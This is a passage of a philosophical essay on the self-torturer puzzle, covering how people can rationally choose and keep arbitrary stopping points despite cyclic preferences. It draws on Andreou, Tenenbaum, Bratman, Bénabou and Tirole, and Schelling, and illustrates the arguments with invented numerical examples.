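In *Choosing Well*, a review of Andreou's book, Adler (2025) begins with what he calls the classical model, in which preferences are rational if and only if they are complete and transitive. By that standard, the self-torturer's preferences are irrational even before she sorts the settings into categories. Budolfson argues that defenders of the classical model can still explain the categories. If her welfare rises to a peak as she turns the dial and then falls, the great settings are those near the peak. The categories then give no reason to abandon the classical model, since it predicts them.

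Andreou can accept that there is a peak and still defend the self-torturer's preferences. As Budolfson describes her view, it can be rational to prefer the setting just past the peak, even for someone who knows that setting is slightly worse for them. Budolfson suggests this might be explained by the principle that it is rational to prefer an option that is significantly better in some respect and not significantly worse in any other. Each step brings a significant gain of $10,000 and an insignificant amount of extra pain. Many people will reject this principle because it implies that it is rational to prefer every step towards agony. Andreou could answer that her rule about categories is meant to stop the series, but then the categories must be based on something other than these preferences, which never favour stopping.

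Thoma's criticism comes from the other side. She agrees that rationality can require someone to act against a preference in order to avoid a bad result over a whole series, but she thinks preferences alone may be enough to identify the bad results. An invented example shows how. Suppose the self-torturer can't feel any change smaller than 20 settings. Between two settings less than 20 apart, she always prefers the higher one. Between settings at least 20 apart, she weighs the money against the pain, and the pain at setting *n* is as bad for her as losing *n*²/500 payments. What remains is worth *n* − *n*²/500 payments:

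| Setting | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net value in payments | 0 | 45 | 80 | 105 | 120 | 125 | 120 | 105 | 80 |

Her preferences still run in a loop, because she prefers every setting to the one before it but prefers 0 to anything above 500.

Thoma takes her rule from the theory of voting and tournaments, where Nicholas Miller introduced it in 1980. One option *covers* another if the agent prefers the first to the second and to everything she likes less than the second. The rule forbids covered options. Setting 250 covers 900, since the self-torturer prefers 250 to 900 and to everything she likes less than 900, such as 890 or 1,000. But 251 does not cover 250, although she prefers 251 to 250, because she likes 270 less than 250 but more than 251. She prefers 250 to 270 because they are far enough apart for her to feel the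 difference. Checking every setting this way leaves those from 241 to 279.

This range is much narrower than the one Portmore's standard of suitability would give, since the chooser prefers every setting from 1 to 499 to both 0 and 1,000. Andreou's complaint about settling for the merely satisfactory applies to most of those settings.

So Andreou goes too far in claiming that, without categories, every setting in the loop would be as permissible as any other. Her categories may still be easier to use. The dial has 500,500 pairs of settings, and the self-torturer could not compare them all with any confidence, but she can tell at once that 900 would be terrible. Thoma accepts that categories can be useful summaries but argues that they are fallible. People usually start from what they like or dislike about each option, then form an overall preference or put the option in a category, and they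 can make a mistake in doing either. If someone prefers an option they consider merely okay to one they consider great, Thoma thinks at least one of those judgments must be wrong.

Tenenbaum has a related doubt. He can see what makes a meal superb as a meal, but he asks what could make a combination of money and pain "great" as a whole. It might be the strength of a person's desires, but he doesn't think that has any role in a theory of instrumental rationality. He adds that he and Andreou may be describing the same thing in different terms. *The Categorial and the Relational in Rational Choice* (Tenenbaum 2024) returns to whether categories can determine which stopping points are acceptable when preferences are cyclic. People do describe whole jobs and holidays as great without first scoring each feature, but when asked why, they talk about the features, which favours Thoma and Tenenbaum.

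Categories also miss small losses. When Alex lost $3 by trading computers in a circle, for example, every outcome might still have counted as great. Andreou therefore adds a principle, quoted by Thoma, that it is irrational to end up with an option that is worse than another available one in a single respect and otherwise identical to it. This works for the computers but causes a problem for Quinn's dial. If settings 300 and 301 feel exactly the same to the self-torturer, and she cares only about money and how she feels, then the settings differ only in money and the principle rules out stopping at 300. It would rule out every setting except the last in the same way. To avoid this, Andreou has to treat the unfelt increase in current as a difference that matters, but the self-torturer's preference for 301 depends on that increase not mattering.

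### When the categories have vague edges

The settings change gradually from great to merely good. Thoma notes that no single step can take the self-torturer from a clearly good setting to one that is clearly only okay, because she would then presumably prefer to stay where she was. So at every setting she can tell herself that one more step will not move her out of the top category. If she reasons like this every week, she will reach 1,000.

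Andreou's word "squarely" gives the chooser some protection, since it requires her to stop at a clear case of a great setting, not a borderline one. This need not conflict with Elson's advice to stop inside a borderline zone. His zone contains the settings that might each be the single best one, while Andreou's borderline cases lie at the edges of the category of great settings, which has many members. If Elson's zone lies in the middle of that category, the chooser can follow both.

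But "squarely" is vague too, and no setting is obviously the last one that is squarely great. The original problem therefore returns if Andreou's rule is supposed to identify the payment she must refuse, but not if the rule is only supposed to sort acceptable stopping points from unacceptable ones. A vague boundary doesn't make every case doubtful. Some men are borderline bald, but a man with a full head of hair is clearly not bald. Similarly, a person who stops at 250 can know that she has done well, and one who stops at 900 can know that she has not, even if neither could say where the change comes.

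Andreou also can't remove the vagueness by making the categories finer. Suppose the self-torturer separates "superb" from "great" and keeps dividing until only setting 250 is in the top category. She would still prefer 251, even though she has put it in a lower category, and on Thoma's view either her preference or her categorization would have to be mistaken. The rule works only if the categories are broad enough that a small step can leave her in the same one.

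### Carlson's method

The philosopher Erik Carlson offered a more definite procedure in *Cyclical Preferences and Rational Choice* (1996). The self-torturer should plan to stop at the highest setting that she prefers to every lower one. Preferring it to the setting just below isn't enough, since setting 1,000 would pass that test.

In the invented example, the method gives setting 259. The closest comparison is with 239, the nearest lower setting that feels different, and she prefers 259 by 0.08 of a payment, or $800. She does not prefer 260 to 240, because they are worth exactly the same to her. No real person could compare levels of lifelong pain this finely. Quinn also denied that the self-torturer's preferences are this exact.

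If her preferences are unclear, she can compare only widely spaced settings. This shortened list is a *filtered series*. Suppose it contains 0, 50, 100 and so on up to 400. She prefers each setting up to 250 to all the lower ones, but she likes 300 less than 250, and 350 and 400 less still. The highest setting she prefers to every lower one is therefore 250. The closest comparison she has to get right is now worth five payments, or $50,000.

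However, she could have used a different series. With the same preferences, the answer changes as follows:

| Settings compared | Stopping point |
|---|---|
| 0, 50, 100, 150 … | 250 |
| 20, 70, 120, 170 … | 270 |
| 0, 60, 120, 180 … | 240 |
| 0, 100, 200, 300 … | 200 |
| 0, 150, 300, 450 … | 300 |

The second series has the same spacing as the first but starts 20 settings higher, which moves the stopping point by 20. In the fourth series, she has to choose 200 because 300 is worth no more to her. None of these differences reflects a change in what she cares about.

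The choice of series does not matter much here, because the values change slowly near the peak. At 200 or 300 she is only five payments worse off than at 250. In this example, any evenly spaced series with gaps of at least 20 stops her within half a gap of 250. Very wide gaps can still do harm. If she compares only 0, 400 and 800, she stops at 400 and loses the equivalent of $450,000. The gaps must be wide enough for her to compare settings clearly and narrow enough not to skip all the good ones, but no exact width is best.

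Carlson's method therefore gives her a reason to stop somewhere near 250 but no reason to prefer 250 to 240. She has to choose a series instead of a setting, and that choice is just as arbitrary. One could call a setting acceptable if at least one sensible series leads to it. The acceptable range would then run from about 200 to 300, though its limits would be vague because "sensible" is vague. That is enough for White's hypothetical-plan rule, which depends on whether a reasonable plan could have included a step and does not need a single correct plan. As White points out, Carlson addresses only where she should plan to stop, not why she should keep to the plan.

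### Picking, drawing lots and just stopping

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, in *Picking and Choosing* (1977), distinguish two ways to select something. People *choose* when they take one option because they prefer it. They *pick* when they are indifferent between the options but would rather have any one of them than none. A shopper facing a shelf of identical soup cans chooses to buy soup and picks a can. The shopper has no reason to take that can rather than the one beside it, but no one thinks the shopper is irrational for taking it.

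Unlike the shopper, the self-torturer isn't indifferent between 250 and 251, because she prefers 251. She can pick between them only if she sets this preference aside. At the outset she has a reason to do so, since she would never settle on a setting if she followed such preferences. The setting only needs to be clearly acceptable, and 250 and 251 both are. White suggests that the best advice may be to pick a setting in the acceptable range "more or less at random".

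If she finds it hard to pick, she can choose at random. Duncan MacIntosh, in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010), argues that when it is vague where it would be best to stop, a rational person would use some technique for breaking the symmetry. She could write the numbers of the acceptable settings on slips of paper and draw one. She would then have an exact answer and wouldn't have to pretend that the number is special.

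She still has to decide which numbers to put in the hat. If the range of acceptable settings has vague edges, she can't list them all, but she can use only clear cases, such as the settings from 245 to 275 in the invented example. Those limits are also arbitrary and leave out some acceptable settings, but she loses nothing by this because every setting she could draw is a good stopping point. The draw would be risky only if she included doubtful settings to avoid leaving out any acceptable ones.

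Tenenbaum and Raffman think that the self-torturer need not name a setting. She can take payments for a while and then stop, as people stop browsing the web and go back to work. Unlike someone picking a soup can, she never chooses from all the options at once, but only decides each week whether to take the next payment. Tenenbaum gives the example of a first-time skydiver. When the guide opens the door, the skydiver needs a moment to collect herself, but if she waits too long the plane will turn back for other customers. No theory could specify the exact moment when she should bend her legs, but people still manage to jump soon enough.

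### Is "soon enough" any guidance?

Mayr (2023) asks in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections* how a requirement like this can guide anyone. Tenenbaum intends his principles to explain how a rational person acts, not just to evaluate the result. Mayr imagines that he wants to read *War and Peace* during his summer holiday, but every day he would rather swim. The theory permits him to do either each day, so it does not help him decide.

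Mayr accepts that rationality can leave him more than one option. If he wants coffee and has no reason to prefer a cappuccino to a latte, rationality requires him to order one of them, but not one in particular. On the beach, however, the requirement to read the book doesn't rule out swimming on any particular day. It is hard to see how the requirement can guide his reading over the whole summer if it never guides what he does on a given day.

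Mayr's second complaint is that the principle can't always guide people, because he thinks a principle can do so only if they can normally tell at the time whether they are complying with it. In a case from Tenenbaum's book, an author watches too much football during the first part of a project, then adopts some rules for writing and finishes a decent book. Tenenbaum concludes that the author was rational throughout. But while he was watching football, the author didn't know that he would later find a way to work, so he could tell only in hindsight whether he had complied. Mayr suggests that Tenenbaum either treat the principle as a standard for judging such projects afterwards or admit that the author was irrational for a while, and he prefers the second option.

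Tenenbaum accepts neither. If the author finished a good book by his own efforts, and his other ends did not suffer, Tenenbaum can't see how pursuing it was irrational. As for the holiday, a person who reads a chapter to finish *War and Peace* is already following the principle. Deciding whether to read today is like deciding which of two permissible films to watch. Tenenbaum holds that "do it enough times" is all the guidance instrumental rationality can give, because an instruction to read at particular moments would forbid other good ways of finishing the book.

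Tenenbaum allows for people who can't rely on themselves. They may need an *intermediate policy*, such as reading ten pages before breakfast. If they expect to keep putting the book off, or even think it likely, then going on without a policy is not a sufficient means to finishing it, and the theory requires them to change course. He also cautions against treating one's own future conduct as something merely to predict, like the weather. Someone who gives up skydiving because she predicts that she will be too cowardly to jump seems to be excusing herself too easily.

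This brings him close to Mayr, who believes that rationality forbids people to run too high a risk of failure by relying on what they will do later. Mayr thinks that a known procrastinator who keeps swimming is open to criticism even if he then breaks a leg, can no longer swim and finishes the novel. They still disagree about whether this needs a new basic principle, but the practical result for the self-torturer is much the same. Unlike the skydiver, who has a few seconds to act before a guide closes the door, the self-torturer has up to nineteen years and nobody to cut off her choice. She should therefore adopt a policy unless she has good reason to trust herself.

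If Budolfson is right that a short trial can't teach her what such a life is like, she should not commit in advance to stopping at a particular setting. Andreou's rule allows her to stop on the near side of the top category, the great settings, but Budolfson argues that she might not yet have adequate grounds for thinking she has reached them. He advises her to continue until she can tell that she has passed the best setting, and then stop.

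He compares this to a game in which someone secretly draws a number from 1 to 1,000. Each day you play, you win $10,000 if the secret number is greater than the number of days you have played, and otherwise you lose $100. You should obviously play until your first loss. The comparison makes the advice look safer than it is. If you go too far in the game, you find out within a day and lose $100. The self-torturer may find out much later. If she can't tell until she is 100 settings past the peak in the invented example, she stops at 350 and is worse off by the equivalent of $200,000, four times what she would have lost by stopping too early at 200.

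There is also no exact first week in which she can tell that she has passed the best setting, because her evidence builds up gradually. She can therefore always wait one more week to be sure. She can avoid this by deciding in advance what sign will make her stop, for example the first week in which the pain wakes her on three nights. This lets her learn from experience, as Budolfson wants, and gives her a test she can apply at the time, which Mayr found missing. She might just as reasonably have chosen two nights or four.

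## Once a stopping point is chosen, why not take one more step?

Suppose the self-torturer has decided to stop in the first week that the pain wakes her on three nights. When that week comes, she is again offered $10,000 to continue. She wants the money, and she knows that her stopping point was arbitrary. Her decision is of little use unless it gives her some reason to refuse.

Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that choosing a stopping point makes it irrational to take one more step. On their dial, where each step pays $100,000, the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 25. When she gets there, she decides to go one step further, and she does stop at 26. She now has $2.6 million instead of $2.5 million, and she can't tell the pain at 26 from the pain at 25. Setting 26 is still in the acceptable range and she prefers it to 25, so Tenenbaum and Raffman can't see what would make her irrational.

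They consider the objection that she was merely lucky to stop at 26, and answer that luck had nothing to do with it, because she controls the dial and knows what each setting brings. They make the same point about MacIntosh's suggestion that she draw a number at random. If she draws 25 and stops at 26, she has not followed the draw, but she has still stopped at an acceptable setting.

This verdict follows from their view that a vague project requires her to stop somewhere but not at any particular setting. A plan does not add a further requirement. According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, she may make one, perhaps to avoid deliberating every week, but she may also reconsider it. On their account, then, she is justified in stopping at 25 but not bound to stop there. At 26 she may again stop or go on, and the same is true at 27. She goes wrong only if she continues until she has clearly gone too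 far.

The stricter policies that Tenenbaum recommends to people who can't rely on themselves have the same weakness. A novelist might commit herself to writing 2,000 words a week. A more exact quota makes it easier for her to make sure that she is not mismanaging the novel. But the quota is also an end, and Tenenbaum holds that people are not rationally required to keep every end they adopt. If she drops the quota in the first inconvenient week and still finishes the novel, she has not violated any principle of his theory.

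### Why a plan might bind

As White observes, people normally think you should revise a plan if it becomes obvious that doing so would serve your interests better. Anyone who thinks the self-torturer must stop at 25 has to explain why her case is different.

Under Quinn's principle, a reasonable strategy still binds her if she foresaw all the facts when she adopted it. Those facts include what she will later prefer, so she may revise her plan only if she learns something new, and at 25 she hasn't.

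The principle is a clear instruction, but it needs some support. The obvious argument for it is that no plan could protect her if the temptations she foresaw when she made it were enough to overturn it. This shows that she had better keep one of her plans before the pain gets bad, but not that she must keep the first one. A self-torturer who gives up her plan at 25 and keeps a new plan at 26 also escapes the agony.

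The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a reason to keep the first plan. Under his no-regret condition, keeping a plan you would now prefer to drop is rational if you reasonably expect to regret dropping it and not to regret keeping it. Bratman thinks that at 25 the self-torturer may reasonably expect to go all the way to 1,000 if she gives up her plan. The decision to stop at 25 was her "best shot" at stopping early, and if she doesn't stick to it, she has little reason to think she will stick to a later one.

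The argument uses her revision as evidence about what she will do later. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence should affect a choice. According to evidential decision theory, it should. According to causal decision theory, only what an action brings about matters, and moving to 26 might be a sign, but not a cause, of her continuing. Bratman thinks that both sides can accept his argument, and Tenenbaum and Raffman do not contest this.

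Tenenbaum and Raffman contest the prediction. If her only possible stopping points were 25 and 1,000, she should stay at 25, and some people may be like that. But a rational self-torturer knows that 1,000 is plainly unacceptable and that several settings above 25 are fine, so she has good reason to expect that she will stop at one of them. Someone might object that any reason to stop at 26 was already present at 25, and that if it wasn't enough then, it never will be. This objection assumes that a reason to stop is enough only if it rules out going on. On their view, the reason permitted her to stop at 25, and it also permits her to stop at 26.

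They are right that one revision need not lead to ruin. But hearing what a rational person would do next is little comfort to the self-torturer. She needs to know what she will do, and she has just seen herself give up a plan for a reason she had already considered when she made it.

White raises a different objection, that plans can't explain what the drifter did wrong, since he never made one. This is a good objection to the view that the self-torturer's only possible mistake is breaking a plan. It leaves open whether a plan binds those who do make one. White says that the case of 25 and 26 doesn't refute plan-based views either, but only shows what they have to explain.

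White's own hypothetical-plan rule doesn't require the chooser to stop at the point she chose. If she planned to stop at 25, a plan to stop at 26 would have been just as reasonable, so she may continue until the last point at which she could reasonably have planned to stop.

### Larry's wasted $200

Perhaps there is something wrong with changing one's mind for no reason, even if each decision would have been fine by itself. Bratman uses *brute shuffling* to mean swapping one commitment for another that seems equally good or can't be compared with it. The philosopher John Broome has also written about such switches.

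Andreou discusses an example from Tenenbaum's 2020 book. Larry is choosing between becoming a professional footballer and staying at home with his children. He can't rank one life above the other or call them exactly equal, and a $200 difference in cost would not settle the choice. He needs a $200 ball and net for football, or a $200 instructional DVD for staying at home. He decides on football and buys the ball and net, but ten minutes later he calls the manager of Barcelona to say that he is going to be a stay-at-home dad.

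Tenenbaum admits that Larry looks foolish but does not think he is irrational. Choosing football was reasonable, and so was choosing his children afterwards, because the money was already gone and the second career would have been permissible even if it had cost $200 more from the start. Larry would be irrational if he kept changing his mind until he no longer had enough money, since he would then have failed to achieve one of his ends.

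Andreou thinks this is too lenient. Suppose repeated changes of mind reduce Larry's finances from good to merely satisfactory. He still has enough money, but he has gained nothing in return for the loss. She also rejects Tenenbaum's verdict on the single switch. Larry ends up at home having spent $400, when he could have been at home having spent $200, and nothing forced the worse outcome on him. If people are answerable for the combined result of their choices, as both philosophers believe, Larry has made a small mistake.

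Andreou's argument is more convincing, partly because of what Tenenbaum says elsewhere. Staying at home with an extra $200 is better than staying at home without it for the same reason that Tenenbaum must buy the excellent car when it costs no more than the pretty good one. Larry never faced that choice at any one moment, but the nonsupervenience thesis gives Tenenbaum in particular reason not to be troubled by this.

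The criticism does not apply to the self-torturer. She wastes nothing when she moves from 25 to 26, and somebody pays her to do it. She also can't avoid ending with an option she ranks below another, because that is true of every setting. Andreou limits her demand to cases in which a person, like Larry, could have chosen an option with nothing ranked above it.

In one respect this makes the self-torturer's changes of mind more dangerous than Larry's. Larry loses money every time he switches, which gives him a reason to stop, whereas she gains money. Her switches also always take her up, because Quinn's dial can't be turned back. If it could, switching among equally good settings might leave her near where she began. Suppose she reaches 250, regards all the settings up to 400 as equally good, and tosses a coin each week to decide whether to advance. She will reach 400 after about 300 weeks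 on average, or less than six years.

### Three grounds for reopening a limit

Reopening a settled stopping point is a kind of renegotiation, whether the same person does it later or other people do. The self-torturer might have any of three reasons to do this.

After deciding on 300, she might learn something new, such as that the current damages her heart or that her daughter needs an expensive operation. She might instead switch to 310 because it now appeals to her as much as 300 does. Or she might take another step for the same reason as before, that it pays $10,000 and feels no different, which is true at every setting from 0 to 999.

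The views differ mainly about the old reason and about switches between equals:

| View | New information | Switch between equals | The old reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Bratman | Allowed if it changes what she expects to regret | A failure to govern her own life over time | Not allowed if she expects to regret it |
| Tenenbaum and Raffman | Allowed | Allowed unless the switches add up to an unacceptable result | Allowed on the same condition |
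| White | Allowed | Allowed if a reasonable plan could have included it | Allowed on the same condition |
| Andreou | Allowed | Not allowed if it wastes something | Allowed while the next setting is squarely in the highest category |

Portmore sides with Quinn about the old reason, at least for someone who has made a resolution against it.

Everyone agrees that new information can justify changing the stopping point, but it isn't always easy to tell what counts as new. White counts only changes that the self-torturer could not reasonably have foreseen. Her daughter's illness qualifies, but a sudden wish for a new kitchen probably doesn't, since she always knew she would find uses for the money. What she learns by living at 300 for a month is a harder case. If Budolfson is right that no short trial could have taught her this, it is new information, but then she will also learn something new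 at 301.

The three grounds for revising also give her different evidence about whether she will revise again. Her daughter needs only one operation, so if she goes to 310 to pay for it, she has little reason to expect another revision at 310. A switch between equals suggests that her limits are not very firm. But if she moves to 301 for the old reason, she will have the same reason at 301, and she now knows that she can abandon a plan because of it. This is the strongest evidence for Bratman's slide, and it comes from the kind of revision that Tenenbaum and Raffman defend.

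### When one lapse predicts the next

The psychiatrist George Ainslie built a theory of self-control on this kind of prediction. His theory concerns *personal rules*, such as diets, savings targets and resolutions to smoke only after meals. Unlike locking away the cigarettes, a personal rule leaves the person tempted and able to give in. Ainslie argues that such rules work when people treat each choice as a precedent for similar choices later. A dieter who thinks only about today's dessert has little reason to refuse it. But if she believes that eating it will make her give in tomorrow and the day after, she is deciding about many desserts at once.

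Ainslie said less about why one lapse should make another more likely. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, explain this by what they call self-reputation. People don't know exactly how much willpower they have. They can't accurately recall later how strong a temptation felt, but they remember what they did, so they judge their willpower by their actions, much as they would judge someone else's. A person who has lapsed concludes that her will is probably weak, and next time she may not think it worth trying to resist.

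The argument depends on her faulty memory. If she could recall exactly how tempted she had been, she would learn nothing new about her willpower from her action, so a lapse would have no further effect on her confidence.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to be strong-willed or weak-willed. Strong-willed people break a limit like hers one time in ten, and weak-willed people break it half the time. If she breaks it today, the probability that she is strong-willed falls from 50 per cent to about 17. If she keeps it, the probability rises to about 64. She should therefore put her chance of breaking the limit next time at 43 per cent if she breaks it today and 24 per cent if she keeps it.

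In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the beliefs people form about themselves also affect how they behave. A lapse therefore causes later lapses as well as being a sign of them, so even a causal decision theorist can count this effect as a reason against taking one more step.

Their model concerns people whose preferences change when a temptation is near. The self-torturer's preferences never change, since she always prefers the next setting. But she too can be unsure whether she will be able to refuse later payments, and that doubt is enough to give her a reason to refuse the present one. On the invented dial used earlier to compare stopping points, setting 250 is worth 125 payments to her, and 400 only 80. Suppose she has planned to stop at 250 and values one more step at a full payment, so she thinks of 251 as worth 126. Suppose also that if she keeps her limit this week, she still has a 10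 per cent chance of drifting to 400 later. Keeping it is then worth 120.5 payments on average.

If breaking the limit leaves the chance of drifting at 10 per cent, breaking it is worth 121.4, and she should take the payment. If breaking it raises the chance to 20 per cent, it is worth only 116.8, and she should refuse. The two options are equally good when the chance rises to just under 12 per cent. An increase of two percentage points in the risk of going much too far is therefore enough reason to refuse, even if she doesn't believe, with Bratman, that she will slide to the end if she gives up her plan. But if her later limits would be exactly as credible after a breach as before it, she has no reason of this kind to keep the present one.

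She had no reason to prefer 250 to 251 when she chose her limit. But once she has told herself that she will stop at 250, going on to 251 damages her confidence in a way that it would not have if she had picked 251. She therefore has a reason to stop at whichever point she happened to choose. Round numbers may make better limits, because Bénabou and Tirole find that people control themselves better with "bright line" resolutions that make a lapse hard to overlook. A written record helps for the same reason.

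When people look back on a lapse, they also ask whether they were weak or the circumstances were special. A self-torturer who goes to 310 to pay for her daughter's operation learns much less about her willpower than she would if she went there for the usual reason. But she has to be able to tell the difference afterwards. Someone who knows that she is good at inventing excuses may refuse to make even sensible exceptions.

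Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why some people's rules become too rigid. If a person is very afraid of looking weak to herself, she treats every decision as a test of her will, even when little is at stake or when giving in would be better. They mention miserliness, workaholism and anorexia as possible results. In their model, such rigidity is more likely when people have little confidence in themselves and can't easily check their own excuses. Tenenbaum describes a milder form, the vice of inflexibility, in people who can't enjoy a beautiful day in March because their work schedule doesn't allow for it. The self-torturer could be similarly inflexible if she refused to leave 300 even to pay for the operation.

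People do set limits like these for themselves. In a survey that Bénabou and Tirole cite, 37 per cent of respondents had a detailed spending budget, and 45 per cent of those said they would spend much more without it. Some people also seem to know that their rules are too strict. When researchers let people choose in advance which prize they would get if they won a lottery, about a quarter chose a luxury such as a massage or a gourmet meal over cash of at least equal value. They explained that they would otherwise have spent the money on something useful like the rent.

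These findings show that people rely on limits, or think they do, but not what makes the limits hold. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether self-reputation makes them hold. The closest evidence they report is an experiment by Kirby and Guastello, which supports the related idea that people resist temptation because they fear that giving in once means giving in again.

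### Threats that a person would not carry out

People sometimes try to keep to a limit by threatening themselves. A smoker who has quit might say that if she ever has another cigarette, she will give up trying and smoke for the rest of her life. If she believes this, she has a strong reason not to smoke one. But if she did smoke one, she would be foolish to carry out the threat when she could forgive herself and quit again. And if she foresees that she will forgive herself, the threat does not deter her.

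The economist Narayana Kocherlakota dealt with this problem in *Reconsideration-proofness* (1996), for people whose preferences change over time and who make decisions indefinitely. Nozawa (2015), in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*, sets out three conditions that a person's strategy must meet. First, she must never gain by departing from it just once. Second, its value to her from now on must be the same whatever has happened so far, including after a lapse. If the value were lower after a lapse, she would switch to the better course she could have followed had she not lapsed. Third, no other strategy that meets the first two conditions may have a higher value.

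One of Nozawa's examples fits the reader who wants a restful night. Suppose her limit is eleven o'clock, and she could read for up to an hour after that. She enjoys each extra minute she reads tonight, but she minds each extra minute she will read tomorrow night twice as much. Each night's score is the number of minutes she reads past eleven that night, minus twice the number she will read past eleven the following night. She cares about tonight's score and, to a lesser extent, about the scores of later nights. If she always stops at eleven, every score is 0.

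Now suppose she considers reading for an extra 40 minutes. Whether this is worth it depends on how she will behave afterwards:

| After tonight's 40 minutes | Tonight's score | Score on each later night |
|---|---|---|
| She stops at eleven every night | 40 | 0 |
| She reads half as long past eleven each night as the night before | 0 | 0 |
| She reads for the full hour past eleven every night | −80 | −60 |

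If she will return to her limit tomorrow, she should break it tonight, because she gains 40 and loses nothing. But she will reason the same way tomorrow, so the limit won't hold. If one late night means she will stay up the full hour every night from then on, she should stop at eleven. But this is the same kind of threat as the smoker's, and she would reconsider it tomorrow, because she could start afresh and score 0 every night instead of −60.

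The middle row avoids both problems. After 40 minutes tonight, she reads for 20 minutes tomorrow, then 10, then 5. Tomorrow's 20 minutes exactly cancel tonight's gain, so she gains nothing by breaking the limit. She won't gain by changing course tomorrow either, since her score will be 20 minus twice 10, which is 0 again. The limit holds because breaking it makes the next night's limit less credible, and because she has no reason to repair the damage any faster.

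In Nozawa's simplest example, the person minds an extra minute of reading tomorrow only as much as she enjoys one tonight. Her limit then holds if she always reads for as long as she did the night before, because ten extra minutes tonight would mean ten extra tomorrow, and she would gain nothing. This works equally well for a limit of five past eleven or half past, so an arbitrary limit can sustain itself without being better than any other. But if she loses track of time one night and reads until twenty to twelve, that becomes her new limit. In both examples, she has no reason to break her limit, but no positive reason to keep it either.

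Kocherlakota's idea is harder to apply when past choices change a person's circumstances, as they do when she saves money. In *Organizational Equilibrium with Capital*, Bassetto, Huo and Ríos-Rull (2018) adapt it to such cases. They keep the requirement that she should never prefer to forget what has happened and start the sequence again, and add that she must not be able to gain by waiting for her later self to start it.

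Bassetto and colleagues' main example is a person who cares too much about the present to save as much as she would like. Suppose that output is proportional to the square root of capital, that she discounts by 10 per cent a period, and that she also counts everything after the present at half its value. By their formulas, she saves 29 per cent of her output if she ignores the effect of her example on her later self. She would like her later self to save 45 per cent. In the equilibrium they propose, she starts at a lower rate and gradually raises it towards 43 per cent.

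She can't begin at 43 per cent because, if her later self were going to save that much anyway, she would do better to save 29 per cent now and let the new regime begin next time. When the sequence starts gently, she gains nothing by waiting, so the penalty for a lapse can be mild. The *Online Appendix for "Institution Building without Commitment"* proves that she can sustain such a sequence by going back to its beginning after any lapse, even if she can hide the record of her past choices from her later self.

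The self-torturer has no such penalty. She can't go back to the beginning, so if she breaks her limit at 300, a fresh start means a new limit at 301, which she ranks slightly above the old one. Sliding to 1,000 would be a terrible punishment, but she would want to reconsider it as soon as she reached 301, just as the smoker would want to quit again. This is Tenenbaum and Raffman's reply to Bratman in economic terms. She therefore can't keep herself at 300 by threatening to slide to 1,000. The prospect of losing confidence in her own willpower, which Bénabou and Tirole describe, might still keep her there, because she couldn't restore that confidence just by deciding to forgive herself.

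## Do arbitrary limits hold in practice?

Laws and institutions also set limits at somewhat arbitrary points, and other people can try to move them. Critics of a new practice often make the slippery slope argument that if the law allows X, people will move by natural steps to Y, which nearly everyone agrees is bad. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Which slopes are slippery?* (1985), notes that people often use this argument about medicine. Some of them fear reaching Y, while others object only that any stopping point before Y would be arbitrary.

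Bernard Williams answers the second complaint by pointing out that it can be reasonable to draw a line somewhere even if no exact place for it is reasonable in itself. Nobody becomes fit to vote on a particular birthday, for example, but a country that therefore refused to set a voting age would have to let infants vote or test everybody.

He also separates reasonable distinctions, which have a decent argument behind them, from effective ones, which people can defend when others challenge them. Tenenbaum and Raffman may be right that stopping at setting 25 is reasonable, but whether a limit there would last depends on how people behave.

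### Why conspicuous limits are easier to hold

The economist Thomas Schelling explained what makes some limits effective in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent of something and comes down to 50 can hold firm there. If she comes down to 49, the other side will assume that she is going to keep conceding. The extra percentage point hardly matters to either side, but people expect a negotiator to stop at half, not at 49 per cent.

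*Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a blog post, retells Schelling's example of soldiers fighting over a city. If one side falls back 13 kilometres, its enemies may expect it to fall back further. If it falls back to the only river in the city, they may believe it will go no further, even if the river is no easier to defend than the streets behind it. The attackers decide how hard to push by guessing where the defenders will make a stand, and the defenders know this. Both sides can settle on the river because it is the only one, but they have no reason to settle on 13 kilometres rather than 14.

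Schelling applied the idea to limits in war. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he observes that nobody used nuclear weapons in the Korean War or gas in the Second World War. He thought "no gas" was a good candidate for a tacit agreement because it was so simple. Allowing some gas would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom, which enemies barely in contact could not have settled.

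Conspicuousness can't be the whole explanation. Japan used gas in China during those years, against an enemy that could not reply in kind, so fear of retaliation must explain much of the restraint in Europe.

According to Schelling, the easiest limits to hold are zero, a round number, or a point where one kind of thing gives way to another. The self-torturer has no enemy to bargain with, but if her limit works as a personal rule, she has to predict her own later choices. She can more easily expect to stop at 300 than at 287. If she has already gone from 300 to 301, she will find it hard to predict where she will stop.

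A limit that is easy to hold may still be a bad one. On the invented dial used earlier, where setting 250 is best, stopping at 300 leaves her worse off by the equivalent of only five payments, while stopping at 0, the most conspicuous setting, leaves her worse off by 125. She is lucky to have a round number near the best setting. The Strategy Bridge's *The Threatening Space Between Napoleon and Nukes* quotes Schelling's worry about cases in which "there is no stable focal point except at the extremes". People in that position may have to choose between a limit that is too strict and one that will not last.

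### The four-hour marathon

Round numbers affect what people do even when nobody enforces them. *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Allen, Dechow and colleagues, 2014) examined 9,789,093 marathon finishing times and found that they cluster just ahead of round numbers such as four hours. If runners cared equally about every minute, the number of finishers should rise and fall smoothly from one minute to the next.

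The pattern arises partly from planning, since a runner can choose a four-hour pace before the start, and partly because runners adjust their effort near the finish. Allen and colleagues found that outside incentives, such as qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, could not account for it, and neither could the influence of other runners or race organisers' pacesetters.

Allen and colleagues' own explanation is that runners treat a round number as a reference point and experience a slower time as a loss. People generally mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. A runner on pace for 4:01 therefore has more reason to speed up than one on pace for 3:58, although a minute is about 0.4 per cent of the total for both. Their simple model of this effect could reproduce the general shape of the finishing times using values that earlier researchers had estimated in laboratories.

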